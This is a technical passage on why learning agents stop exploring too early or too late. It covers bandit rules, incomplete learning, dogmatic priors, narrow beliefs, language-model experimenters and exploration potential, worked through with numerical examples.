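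*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) notes that both greedy agents and knowledge-gradient agents may never learn everything they need to know. *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2023) shows that even when only the final recommendation matters, the knowledge gradient doesn't identify the best arm as efficiently as possible in the long run. Its proposed replacement also looks just one step ahead, but uses a different measure of the evidence about which arm is best. The knowledge gradient's inefficiency therefore comes partly from what it measures, not only from how far ahead it looks.

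### Expected improvement samples rivals too rarely

Expected improvement is a popular rule for finding the best of several options from noisy measurements, such as the best settings for a machine. It measures the option with the highest value of

E[max(θᵢ − m*, 0)],

where θᵢ is the option's unknown true value and m* is the highest current estimate. This asks how far the option's true value might exceed the present best estimate. Unlike the knowledge gradient, it doesn't ask how much one more measurement would reveal.

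The rule never gives an uncertain option a score of zero, but *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* (Qin, Klabjan and Russo, 2017) explains that it is still too greedy. Once one option is probably the best, the rule spends nearly all further measurements on it. The paper cites Ryzhov's result that the combined number of measurements of all the other options grows only with the logarithm of the total number of measurements.

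For example, suppose there are two options, the standard deviation of the noise equals the gap between their true values, and the agent's estimates are about right. An agent following the rule measures the worse option about five times in the first 10,000 measurements and about eight times in the first million. Measuring the better option again makes its estimated value more precise, but the agent can't become much more certain about how the two compare while it has so few measurements of the worse one.

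Qin and colleagues fix this by having the agent choose at random between two options for each measurement. One is the option with the highest expected improvement, and the other is the option most likely to improve on that one by a large amount, given the uncertainty about both. By default, each is chosen with probability one half. In the long run, the agent then spends half of its measurements on the favourite and divides the rest among the others so that the evidence against each is equally strong. The probability it assigns to a wrong option being best falls exponentially, at no less than half the fastest possible rate.

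The slow sampling is a fault only if the measurements themselves earn no reward. According to *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016), the bandit rules with the lowest possible long-run regret also measure inferior arms only a logarithmic number of times. This makes sense for them because each pull of an inferior arm loses reward. An agent judged only on its final choice loses no reward by pulling inferior arms, so it can test the rivals much more. Expected improvement also keeps returning to the rivals, however rarely, so it doesn't permanently exclude them in these problems.

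### An optimal plan can also stop

The failures so far come from looking only one step ahead. An agent that plans perfectly can also stop too early, because the optimal plan may be to give up on an action that is in fact the best. Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied it with a seller who can choose between a few prices. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, describe his question as whether an optimal agent that discounts the future will try the best arm infinitely often. Such an agent may try that arm only a finite number of times.

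Suppose an agent can choose between two arms. One succeeds with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, and the agent initially thinks both equally likely. A success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0. The other arm is known to give a reward of 0.5 every time. Each success multiplies the odds that the uncertain arm is good by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7, so the agent's belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. The optimal plan is to pull the uncertain arm until failures outnumber successes by some number k, and then switch to the known arm forever.

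If the arm is good, the difference will usually move in its favour, but an unlucky start can still trigger the switch. Let ρ be the probability that failures ever get ahead by one. The first pull fails with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, and failures must then make up two steps to get ahead by one. Therefore

ρ = 0.3 + 0.7ρ².

The relevant solution is ρ = 3/7. (The other solution, ρ = 1, would apply if the arm failed at least as often as it succeeded.) For failures to get ahead by k, they have to gain one step k times, each with probability 3/7, so the agent abandons a good arm forever with probability (3/7)ᵏ. This is 43 per cent for k = 1, 18 per cent for k = 2 and 8 per cent for k = 3.

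The value of k depends on how much the agent discounts the future:

| Discount factor | Optimal k | Agent's probability that the arm is good when it quits | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.155 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.073 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.033 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

k is finite because continuing lowers the expected total reward once failures are far enough ahead. The agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can always continue until the lead of failures over successes grows by one, then quit. Compared with quitting now, this raises its expected total by 11.6 if the arm is good and lowers it by 0.48 if the arm is bad. When failures lead by three, the arm is good with probability 0.073, so continuing gains 0.073 × 11.6 − 0.927 × 0.48, or about 0.40. When failures lead by four, the probability is only 0.033, so continuing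 loses about 0.09 and the agent quits.

Discounting is essential here because it limits how much the agent can gain from a good arm. Each pull of a good arm earns 0.2 more than the known arm, so with a discount factor of 0.99, pulling it forever is worth at most 20 extra units. Each further net failure lowers the chance that the arm is good, until 20 times that chance is less than what the agent expects to lose by continuing. As the discount factor approaches 1, both the limit and k grow without bound. A knowledge-gradient agent quits at k = 1 whatever its discount factor, because one success would only bring the estimate back to 0.5.

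Correa, Mari and Xia (2020), in *Dynamic pricing with Bayesian updates from online reviews*, use the same structure to model a seller who doesn't know whether a new product is good. Each buyer leaves a positive or negative review, which changes what later buyers will pay. The seller may sell below production cost for a while, because further reviews could show that the product is good. But if the probability that it is good falls below a threshold, the seller withdraws it. If the product is in fact good, there are then no new reviews to correct the mistake. In one of their examples, the next sale loses money once the probability falls below 0.5, but the seller continues until it falls to about 0.33.

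Later work extended Rothschild's result. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, Banks and Sundaram proved in 1992 that learning can be incomplete for general reward distributions if the prior contains finitely many hypotheses. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) gave a simple proof for discounted bandits more generally.

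### Why some agents keep learning anyway

An agent can stop learning about an action only if it can do something else that provides no evidence about that action. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) shows this with a bandit in which all the arms depend on a single unknown number, Z. The average payoff of each arm is a known constant plus Z times a known coefficient. If none of the coefficients is zero, every pull provides evidence about Z, so the agent learns Z whatever it does, and even a greedy agent eventually settles on the best arm.

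The result changes if one arm's payoff doesn't depend on Z. Pulling this arm doesn't change the agent's belief, so once the arm looks best, it will continue to look best. Mersereau and colleagues assume that Z and the noise are normally distributed and that this arm looks best under some beliefs. They prove that both greedy and optimal agents then have some chance of settling on it even though another arm is better. The known arm in the previous example has the same effect.

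A seller choosing prices can get stuck even though nearly every price is informative. In the example from the first section, a seller who gives the second demand curve a probability of two-thirds charges the uninformative price of 1. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts with a different belief can move towards two-thirds. As the belief approaches two-thirds, the price approaches 1 and each sale provides less information. The belief can't jump past two-thirds, so the seller can get stuck there without planning to stop learning.

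Harrison and colleagues also calculate how often this happens. Let q₀ be the initial probability of the second curve and q* the probability at which the seller gets stuck. If q₀ is below q* and the first curve is correct, the chance of getting stuck is

q₀(1 − q*) / [q*(1 − q₀)].

This is one half when q₀ is one half and q* is two-thirds. If the second curve is correct, the seller always gets stuck, because its belief can't reach certainty without passing two-thirds. In simulations split evenly between the two curves, the average loss after 500 customers equaled the ideal revenue from about 27 customers and was still growing steadily.

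This seller considers only the next sale, but planning ahead doesn't always solve the problem. According to Harrison and colleagues, McLennan proved in 1984 that an optimal seller who discounts future revenue can also end up at an uninformative price. But even a short-sighted seller can learn by accident. With a different pair of demand curves, the price that maximises immediate revenue jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes. This skips the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller always keeps learning and soon discovers which curve is correct.

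A changing world doesn't always restart learning either. Keskin and Zeevi study agents that repeatedly estimate an unknown number and then act as though the estimate were exact. They show that such an agent can settle on a wrong estimate even if the true number keeps fluctuating. The agent avoids this if the number moves away from the uninformative point fast enough. Varying its own actions is more reliable, because this produces the comparisons the agent needs.

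### A prior that makes exploration look dangerous

In the examples so far, the agent stops exploring after disappointing or uninformative results. It may also never explore at all because of its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs an extreme case, called the dogmatic prior, for AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent that gives some probability to every computable environment.

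Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior of this kind and any computable policy, however bad. They then add one hypothesis, under which the world behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever departs from the policy, it falls into a trap and receives zero reward forever. The new prior gives this trap hypothesis a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number.

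Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's value is the average of its future rewards, weighted by the discounting. Under the trap hypothesis, departing from the policy has a value of zero. Otherwise it has a value of at most 1. The agent therefore expects at most

ε/(1 + ε)

from departing, which is less than ε. If it expects more than ε from following the policy, it follows it.

For example, if ε is 0.05, the trap hypothesis has a probability of 0.952, and departing from the policy looks worth at most 0.048. An agent that earns 0.1 per step from the policy will keep following it, even if another action would pay 1 every time.

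Experience can't correct this belief while the agent follows the policy, because the trap hypothesis and the ordinary prior assign the same probability to everything it observes. By Bayes' rule, their relative probabilities don't change, so the trap hypothesis still has a probability of 0.952 after a million steps. One departure from the policy would show whether the trap exists, but the agent believes this would almost certainly end all its future reward. It departs only if it comes to expect very little reward from following the policy.

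The agent's prior also gives a positive probability to every computable environment, including the real one. In many prediction problems, this is enough to correct a bad prior, because the predictor sees what happens next whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter point out that a different universal prior changes the error bounds for such predictors only by a constant. They prove that no comparable guarantee exists for AIXI, since its actions determine which evidence it sees.

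The dogmatic prior is deliberately extreme, because its trap hypothesis has to fit one policy exactly and starts with nearly all the probability. But a milder version of the problem needs only an agent that is moderately pessimistic about an action and has a tolerable alternative. If the agent can earn 0.5 safely and thinks another action has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a trap, it values that action at 0.4 at most and never tries it.

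### Accurate predictions about the wrong actions

An agent with a dogmatic prior can learn to predict the results of its own actions very well, which is called on-policy learning. Off-policy learning means learning what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take. AIXI generally doesn't learn off-policy, unlike the knowledge-seeking agent described earlier.

As a Bayesian agent gathers evidence, the hypotheses that remain plausible agree more and more about the results of the actions it takes. They may still disagree completely about actions it has not tried. Observations do not change the relative probabilities of hypotheses that differ only about untried actions, so the agent's predictions about those actions continue to depend on its prior.

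For example, the seller who always charges 1 predicts that half of its customers will buy, which is correct under both demand curves. At a price of 1.33, the chance of a sale is 0.2 under the first curve and 0.4 under the second. The seller's forecast for that price is 0.33, which is wrong in both cases and never improves. The seller can't discover this error by checking its forecasts against its sales records, because it never charges 1.33.

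### Whether stopping is a mistake

One defense of the Bayes-optimal agent is that it stops exploring only when continuing would lower its expected total reward. In the bandit with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 quits when its probability that the arm is good falls to 0.033. Its calculation already includes the chance that it is abandoning a good arm. No other plan has a higher expected total reward under the same prior and discount factor.

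This is a good answer to the charge that incomplete learning is irrational, but some agents still lose reward. If 1,000 such agents each face an uncertain arm, and half of the arms are good, about 17 agents will abandon a good one forever. Each of them then earns 0.2 less per round on average than an agent that knew the arm was good. The rule is still the best on average for someone who values the future as the agents do, but someone who cares equally about all future rounds would want them to explore for longer.

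The reply also depends on the prior. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* notes that a Bayes-optimal design maximises expected reward averaged over the prior, not in each possible world. In its comparisons, other designs did better for some true success rates. If the worlds agents meet are unlike those that are likely under the prior, the average under the prior is a poor predictor of how well they will do.

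This defence doesn't apply to one-step agents. An agent that doesn't run the noisy version of test Y gives up expected reward, because a two-test plan has a higher expected payoff under the agent's own belief. The same is true of the knowledge-gradient agent that abandons arm 2 after one zero. Both mistakes come from the one-step approximation, and planning further ahead would correct them without any change to the prior or the discount factor.

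The agent with the dogmatic prior does maximise expected reward under its own belief, but this defence proves very little. Leike and Hutter show that for any policy and any finite lifetime, some prior that gives every computable environment a positive probability makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones. An agent that explores thoroughly and one that repeats its first action until the end can therefore both be Bayes-optimal, each under its own prior.

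## Hypotheses the agent's belief leaves out

The dogmatic prior at least gives every computable world some probability. Most practical agents consider far fewer hypotheses. They compute both information gain and expected reward gain from those hypotheses, so neither score gives them a reason to test one that their belief leaves out.

An agent whose belief leaves out the true hypothesis can apply a good score correctly and still go wrong, and changing the score won't help. Most of the earlier faults were in the score itself. For example, the knowledge-gradient agent that abandons arm 2 after one zero has a reasonable belief but scores its options badly, so a better score would help it.

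### Zero probability

Suppose the three-hypothesis example has a fourth hypothesis, D, which is true but which the agent hasn't thought of. Under D, decisions a, b and c give no reward and a fourth decision, d, gives a reward of 6. Test Z would reveal whether D is true. Z would come back negative under A, B and C, so the agent calculates its information gain as zero. No result that the agent considers possible would change its decision, so the expected reward gain is zero too. If the agent had given D a probability of 0.01, Z would have had an information gain of 0.081 bits and an expected reward gain of 0.06.

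The agent's other tests now mislead it. X rules out A and Y rules out C, which leaves B with a probability of 1. The entropy is then zero, so every further test scores zero on both measures. The agent picks b and gets no reward. Bayes' rule can't correct the agent's belief, because it never raises a probability of zero.

With noisy results, an agent's belief settles on whichever of its hypotheses predicts them least badly. Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 40 or 60 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 90 per cent. After 90 heads in 100 flips, it favours 60 per cent by more than a hundred trillion to one. Another flip has almost no information gain, yet the agent still expects only 60 heads from the next 100 flips. It could discover that both hypotheses are wrong by comparing its forecasts with the results, but neither information gain nor expected reward gain includes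 that comparison.

### Beliefs that are too narrow

An agent's belief may include the true hypothesis but become too narrow too quickly, often because the agent can only approximate its posterior. Suppose an agent flips the earlier coin with an unknown bias, and its belief after ten flips is already as narrow as it should be after a hundred. It then expects the next flip to give 0.007 bits of information instead of 0.058, about an eighth of the correct value. If the agent uses the square root of the gain as a bonus, the bonus is still only about a third of what it should be.

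Overconfidence can reduce expected reward gain more than it reduces information gain. In the knowledge-gradient example, the arm with an estimated payoff of 9 scored 0.083. If an overconfident agent expects one more sample to change that estimate by only half as much, the score falls to 0.004.

### When all the models agree by accident

Some agents, such as Plan2Explore, explore where the predictions of several models differ. Suppose an agent draws five hypotheses from the original belief about A, B and C. C has a probability of 0.05, so there is a 77 per cent chance that none of the five is C. Test Y, which checks whether C is true, then scores zero because all five hypotheses predict the same result. In 6 per cent of cases, all five draws are the same hypothesis, so every test scores zero. The agent would need 59 draws for a 95 per cent chance of including C.

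Considering more theories doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same way. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes such a failure in two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, which had to discover equations by choosing their own experiments. Each equation had a narrow peak inside a gap in the models' initial data. Sparse data can miss such a peak, and standard methods for choosing between theories penalise extra parameters until the data clearly require them. Working theories without a peak can therefore make the same predictions in the gap. When the models chose experiments based on where their theories disagreed, they moved away from the gap. They succeeded when they measured inside the gap early, found a clear anomaly and then revised their theories step by step across the peak.

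### A representation that merges different situations

The way an agent describes the world can also leave out hypotheses. Many agents sort raw observations into a smaller set of labels and treat situations with the same label as identical. If two such situations call for different actions, no hypothesis stated in those labels can express the difference. Kandemir and Çelikok study agents that must choose between ways of labelling, called abstractions, while they explore.

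One example has four states: a start, two middle states called U and V, and a goal. From the start, either action leads to U or V at random. In U, only action a has a small chance of reaching the goal, where the agent earns 1 per step until the episode ends. In V, only action b has that chance. Every other move leads back to U or V at random. The true abstraction gives U and V separate labels, while a coarse one labels both "middle".

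The agent picks the abstraction that better predicts its own labels. With the coarse abstraction, it can correctly predict "middle" nearly every time. With the true one, it has to predict whether U or V comes next, and the two are equally likely, so the true abstraction loses about 0.69 nats of predictive score on each such move. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, apart from a one-off allowance for chance, the coarse abstraction gains at least 0.44 nats on the true one per episode, whatever the agent does. After enough episodes, the agent almost certainly chooses the coarse abstraction.

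The data the agent then collects fit the abstraction it chose. An agent that can't tell U from V picks the right action half the time. With ten-step episodes, the right action reaches the goal with probability 1/32 and the wrong one never does, so each action appears to reach the goal with probability 1/64. The coarse abstraction predicts exactly this, and the prediction stays correct for as long as the agent acts on the coarse labels, even if it explores with a well-calibrated bonus. Predicting rewards as well doesn't reveal the mistake, because both abstractions predict them perfectly. The agent earns an average of 0.54 per episode, but could earn 1.05 with the true abstraction.

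An agent that predicted its raw observations would detect the difference between U and V, but it might also become curious about observations for their own sake. In a second example, one action leads to a single state that gives a reward of 0.5. The other leads at random to one of many states that look different but all give slightly less. The agent already knows the labels, the transitions between them and the rewards, so it has nothing useful left to learn. But it doesn't know how often each of the many observations occurs, and each visit to these states provides at least 0.09 nats of information about this until the number of visits exceeds half the number of states.

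Suppose there are 2,000 of these states, each gives a reward of 0.4, and the agent values one nat at 2 units of reward. The bonus is then at least 0.18, while the worse action gives up only 0.1 in reward, so a greedy agent takes the worse action in each of its first 1,000 episodes. The agent's belief contains everything it needs here, so the fault is in the score, whereas the fault in the example with U and V is in the belief.

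Kandemir and Çelikok show that an existing algorithm, GOLF, avoids both problems. It scores every abstraction by how well it predicts the same quantity, the reward still to come. An abstraction that merges states U and V can't represent that action a is worth more in U than in V. GOLF keeps all the value estimates whose errors are close to the smallest achievable, and acts on the most optimistic of them. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps. GOLF chooses only among the candidate abstractions it is given, and the proof assumes that the true one is among them.

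### Finding a rule when the truth is on the list

The score's contribution is easier to see when the agent's list of hypotheses is certain to include the truth. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) simulates a game of this kind with three coloured balls. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It names a colour and learns whether the answer is correct. The centre ball is the cue. If it is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball.

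The agent starts by treating 81 rules as equally likely. Each rule specifies which ball is the cue and which position each cue colour points to. The agent already knows how the rest of the game works. It seeks information about the colours it hasn't seen (states), how colours and answers lead to feedback (parameters) and which rule is true (models). It commits to a rule when the odds for that rule exceed e¹⁶, about 9 million to one.

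Friston and colleagues simulated 64 games, then repeated them with the same sequences of balls but without some kinds of information gain. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones.

| Information the agent seeks | Average trials to find the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Models, parameters and states | 19.4 | 150 |
| States only | 28.5 | 89 |
| None | No rule found within 64 trials in about half the games | 51 |

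The three terms were removed one at a time in only a single game. With all three, the agent found the rule on trial 18. Without the term for information gain about models, two rules were still plausible after 32 trials. When the term for parameters was also removed, two rules were equally plausible at the end, and the agent had nearly committed to a wrong one on trial 15. With no information gain at all, the evidence barely favoured any rule. The 64 games therefore show that seeking information helps, but not how much the term for models adds to the other two.

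In one of the 64 games, the agent committed to the wrong rule after six trials. With exact probabilities, evidence this strong for a wrong rule would appear in fewer than one game in 100,000, so the agent's belief was almost certainly too narrow, possibly because the agent approximates its posterior by treating its beliefs about the colours and about the feedback as independent. When the agent commits, it replaces its belief with the chosen rule, so in this game its belief excluded the true rule from then on.

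### When a language model supplies the hypotheses

A language model that asks questions to find something out rarely starts with a complete list of hypotheses. It usually considers the ones it generates itself. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *BED-LLM* using Twenty Questions, a game where the player must identify a hidden item with up to twenty yes-or-no questions.

In their method, the language model generates candidate items and checks each one against all earlier answers. It discards those that don't fit and gives the rest equal probability. It then proposes several questions, predicts the answer to each question for each candidate, and asks the question with the highest information gain. Without the check, even GPT-4o often suggested items that earlier answers had ruled out. It also became confident too early, and both problems got worse as the game went on.

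Choudhury and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, which shows whether a failure comes from the score or from the belief. They tested six language models on three sets of 100 items: animals, celebrities and things. The table averages the success rates over the 18 combinations of model and set.

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71 |
| Entropy of the forecast replaces information gain | 58 |
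| The model judges for itself which question is most informative | 39 |
| No check of candidates against earlier answers | 27 |
| The model simply asks questions, without this method | 30 |

Replacing the score with a cruder one lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, and having the model estimate informativeness without a formula lowered it by 32. Leaving the candidates in the belief unchecked lowered it the most. Choosing questions by the correct formula for information gain then did slightly worse than letting the model choose its questions freely.

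The check can only remove candidates. Nobody gave the models the list of 100 items, so an item that a model didn't generate had no influence on its choice of question. But the model can still add that item later, because it can generate new candidates as the game continues. When only one candidate is left, it asks whether that is the answer, and if the reply is no, it has to look for others. The agent that left out D had no such step to make it look for other hypotheses.

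In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to ask informative questions so they wouldn't have to estimate information gain during the game. The training more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, and playing required less than a twenty-fifth of the computation that BED-LLM uses. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

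The score and the belief both limit this approach. The models rarely guessed specific items at first, so Hartmann and colleagues first rewarded only success and added the reward for information gain later. They calculated information gain from candidates the model itself generated, so the training did not directly reward the model for thinking of items it had overlooked.

### Adults and language models as experimenters

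*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language models on a task with a fixed set of hypotheses. The learner is given four objects, some of which are "nexioms" that can switch on a machine. Under one rule, any nexiom is enough, and under the other, all the nexioms have to be on the machine together. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, there are 32 hypotheses, or five bits of uncertainty. The learner tests any combination of objects, sees whether the machine switches on, and decides when to stop.

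The study had 306 adult participants in three groups of 102, and half of each group faced each rule. People in the first group chose their own tests. Each person in the second group only watched the tests of a partner from the first group. People in the third group proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead. Six language models also chose their own tests, in 24 trials for each rule.

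| Learner choosing its own tests | Fully correct, "any" rule (%) | Fully correct, "all" rule (%) | Average tests in correct "all" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94 | 67 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96 | 63 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100 | 33 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46 | 4 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, while the other five models did worse than adults under the "all" rule. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even the strong models generally did worse than the best people, but they chose those people because they had answered everything correctly. All six models are also at least a generation old.

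The information from each test was measured as the fall in entropy, with all the remaining hypotheses treated as equally likely. People and the stronger models eliminated most hypotheses within the first few tests under the "any" rule, but took much longer under the "all" rule. The best adults eliminated hypotheses most efficiently, and those who solved the "all" rule averaged 8.5 tests.

The difference between the rules follows from how many hypotheses each test eliminates. If one object switches the machine on by itself, only 9 of the 32 hypotheses remain, a gain of 1.83 bits. If it doesn't, 23 remain, a gain of 0.48 bits. When the machine needs two nexioms together, a single object never switches it on, so a learner who begins with single objects always gets the smaller gain. A successful adult's 11.2 tests yield at most five bits in total, or 0.45 bits per test.

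Some of the adults probably stopped too soon. Under the "all" rule, they ran 9.6 tests on average, but those who got everything right ran 11.2, which implies that the rest averaged only about six. They may have stopped early partly because they never considered the "all" rule, which would have left them little reason to test combinations. The adults learned that there were two possible rules only after they had finished testing, and earlier studies found that adults tend to assume the "any" rule.

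The groups that didn't control their tests show that good evidence isn't enough to identify the right objects. Under the "all" rule, 69 per cent of people who chose their own tests identified them, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched. The watchers saw the same results, so the difference must come from what each group concluded from those results. Only 12 per cent of people who proposed tests but saw other results identified the right objects.

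### Whether language-model agents stop too soon

Agents that run experiments often stop before using all the tests they are allowed. In *CausaLab* (2026), where language models experiment on a simulated system to work out its causal structure, successful and failed runs both left about half of the permitted experiments unused. The failed runs typically ended with hypotheses that contradicted the agent's own data, which is a failure to revise beliefs to fit the evidence. A larger budget improved results only modestly, but adding a single verification step helped.

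*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) traces part of the problem to the step where an agent derives predictions from its hypotheses. Seven language models chose the right diagnosis 88 to 100 per cent of the time when they were given each hypothesis's predictions, 51 to 74 per cent when they had to derive the predictions themselves, and 9 to 58 per cent in live investigations. Information gain and expected reward gain both depend on these predictions, so an agent that gets them wrong can misjudge how useful a test will be before running it.

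In one live session of 24 experiments, an agent committed to a wrong diagnosis even though its earlier results had consistently favoured the true one. None of those results was decisive on its own. The agent did not run a decisive test until experiment 22, after it had committed and could no longer change its answer. Its diagnosis predicted a value of 0.79, but it observed 0.60.

*Unsatz* (2026) tests agents that have to work out the structure of a scientific model as well as its numerical values. The best of nine language models solved 48 of 80 simulated worlds. Even agents that identified the right hidden variables or connections wrote inadequate equations for them, and accepted revisions because they fitted the existing data better. The paper recommends testing a candidate under conditions where it could fail, instead of those the agent fitted it to. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery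 via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) has the agent compare its hypothesis with rivals and return to unresolved questions before submitting a final answer. A test where the candidate could fail may reveal a problem even if the agent hasn't thought of the right hypothesis, whereas comparing rivals helps only if it has.

Agents can also stop too late. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied language models that look up information with tools. When a source failed, the models judged its results useless but usually kept querying it. Without help, they rarely gave an answer even after judging five results useless, and with a stated budget, they tended to use all of it. Their belief about the source was correct, and based on that belief, the information gain and expected reward gain from another query would both have been close to zero.

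## What guarantees enough exploration, and what it costs

Some rules guarantee that an agent whose hypotheses include the truth will eventually act almost as well as an agent that knew the truth would from the same position. This property is called asymptotic optimality, and Bayes-optimal agents generally lack it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents Orseau's proof that a Bayes-optimal agent that considers every computable environment can end up forever earning less than it could, by half the maximum reward. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring.

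### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

As with the dogmatic prior, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is the discounted average of its future rewards. At each step, the agent's gap is the value of the best policy from its present situation minus the value of its own policy. There are three common standards:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: the gap approaches zero with probability 1.
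- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average gap over all steps so far approaches zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap approaches zero.

In each case, the agent must meet the standard in every environment on its list. The weak standard allows large mistakes to continue forever if they become rare enough. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and an agent pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so its average gap shrinks towards zero. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at each mistake, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

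An agent that meets any of these standards across all computable environments can never permanently stop exploring. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 either forever or until some unknown step, and 1 from then on. However many times the second action has given 0, it might have started giving 1 since the agent last tried it. A more complicated change may take many steps to detect, so the agent must also sometimes explore for its entire effective horizon, the number of steps that account for nearly all the discounted weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps account for 99 per cent of that weight.

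This makes the strong standard hard to meet, because the gap jumps whenever the agent is certain to explore. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. A randomised policy can keep exploring forever while making exploration less and less likely. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps.

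That simple schedule can still miss opportunities to learn. If these appear only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will on average explore at just one of those steps in its whole life. The agent needs some way to recognise when there is something to learn.

### Exploration potential

Leike proposes a measure of how much exploration an agent still needs. For each hypothesis, the agent takes the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It compares the policy's value under the hypothesis with its own overall estimate of the policy's value, and averages the differences:

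EP = Σₕ P(h | data) × | V(πₕ, h) − V̂(πₕ) |,

where πₕ is the best policy under hypothesis h, V(πₕ, h) is its value if h is true, and V̂(πₕ) is the agent's estimate.

In the three-hypothesis example, the agent estimates the payoffs of actions a, b and c at 0.91, 0.895 and 0.30. Their payoffs are 1, 1 and 6 under the hypotheses that make them the best actions (A, B and C respectively). The exploration potential is therefore 0.55 × 0.09 + 0.40 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 5.7 = 0.377, and about three-quarters of it comes from C. Test X, which checks A, would lower it to 0.311 on average, and test Y, which checks C, would lower it to 0.046. Even the noisy version of Y from the section on stopping early, which has a one-step expected reward gain of zero, would lower it to 0.365.

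Leike proves that this quantity limits the loss of an agent that switches to the greedy policy, the one with the highest estimated value:

gap ≤ [V̂(greedy) − V(greedy)] + EP / P(truth | data).

The first term is the agent's error about the policy it is following. The second bounds its error about the truly best policy. That error, multiplied by the posterior probability of the truth, is one of the terms in the sum for EP. Since no term is negative, the error can't exceed EP divided by that probability. The greedy policy's estimated value is at least as high as the best policy's, so the gap between their true values is at most the sum of the two errors.

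The first term shrinks to zero as the agent follows the greedy policy, because the agent learns the value of what it does. The second term is EP divided by the posterior probability of the truth. That probability doesn't approach zero if the truth was among the Bayesian agent's initial hypotheses, so if EP approaches zero, the gap does too. But the guarantee is weak when the truth looks improbable. If the truth has a posterior probability of 0.001, EP has to fall to 0.00001 before the second term is as low as 0.01. The agent can compute EP but not this bound, because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

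Following the greedy policy from the start usually won't bring EP to zero. The agent needs a separate source of exploration that it gradually phases out.

Leike also proves a converse, that EP approaches zero if an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean and each environment has a strongly unique optimal policy. Strong uniqueness means that any policy whose value approaches the best must also become indistinguishable from the optimal policy in the agent's value estimates. Without this condition, an agent could settle on one of two very different policies that earn the same reward and stay wrong about the other. EP would then stay above zero even though the agent lost no reward.

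### Leike's bandits

Information gain about the whole environment has no such connection to reward. Leike's example is a bandit with three arms whose rewards are normally distributed with means of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Every arm provides the same amount of information, so an agent that maximises information gain pulls all three equally often. In 3,000 rounds it would pull the third arm about 1,000 times and lose about 1,600 units of reward on that arm alone, although a few pulls would show that the arm is bad. An agent guided by exploration potential concentrates on the first two arms, and the number of times it pulls the third grows only logarithmically.

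An agent that sought information about the optimal policy, as information-directed sampling does, would also avoid the third arm. Leike notes that this information is also necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality, but it is measured in bits, whereas exploration potential is measured in units of reward.

Leike then measured how well several algorithms explored a bandit whose four arms paid 1 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. A strategy that always pulled the first arm earned the most but hardly lowered its exploration potential. Thompson sampling kept lowering its exploration potential, as did an agent that pulled the arms in turn and one that sometimes chose at random, though random choice was less effective. An algorithm that was given the total number of rounds stopped exploring after about 700.

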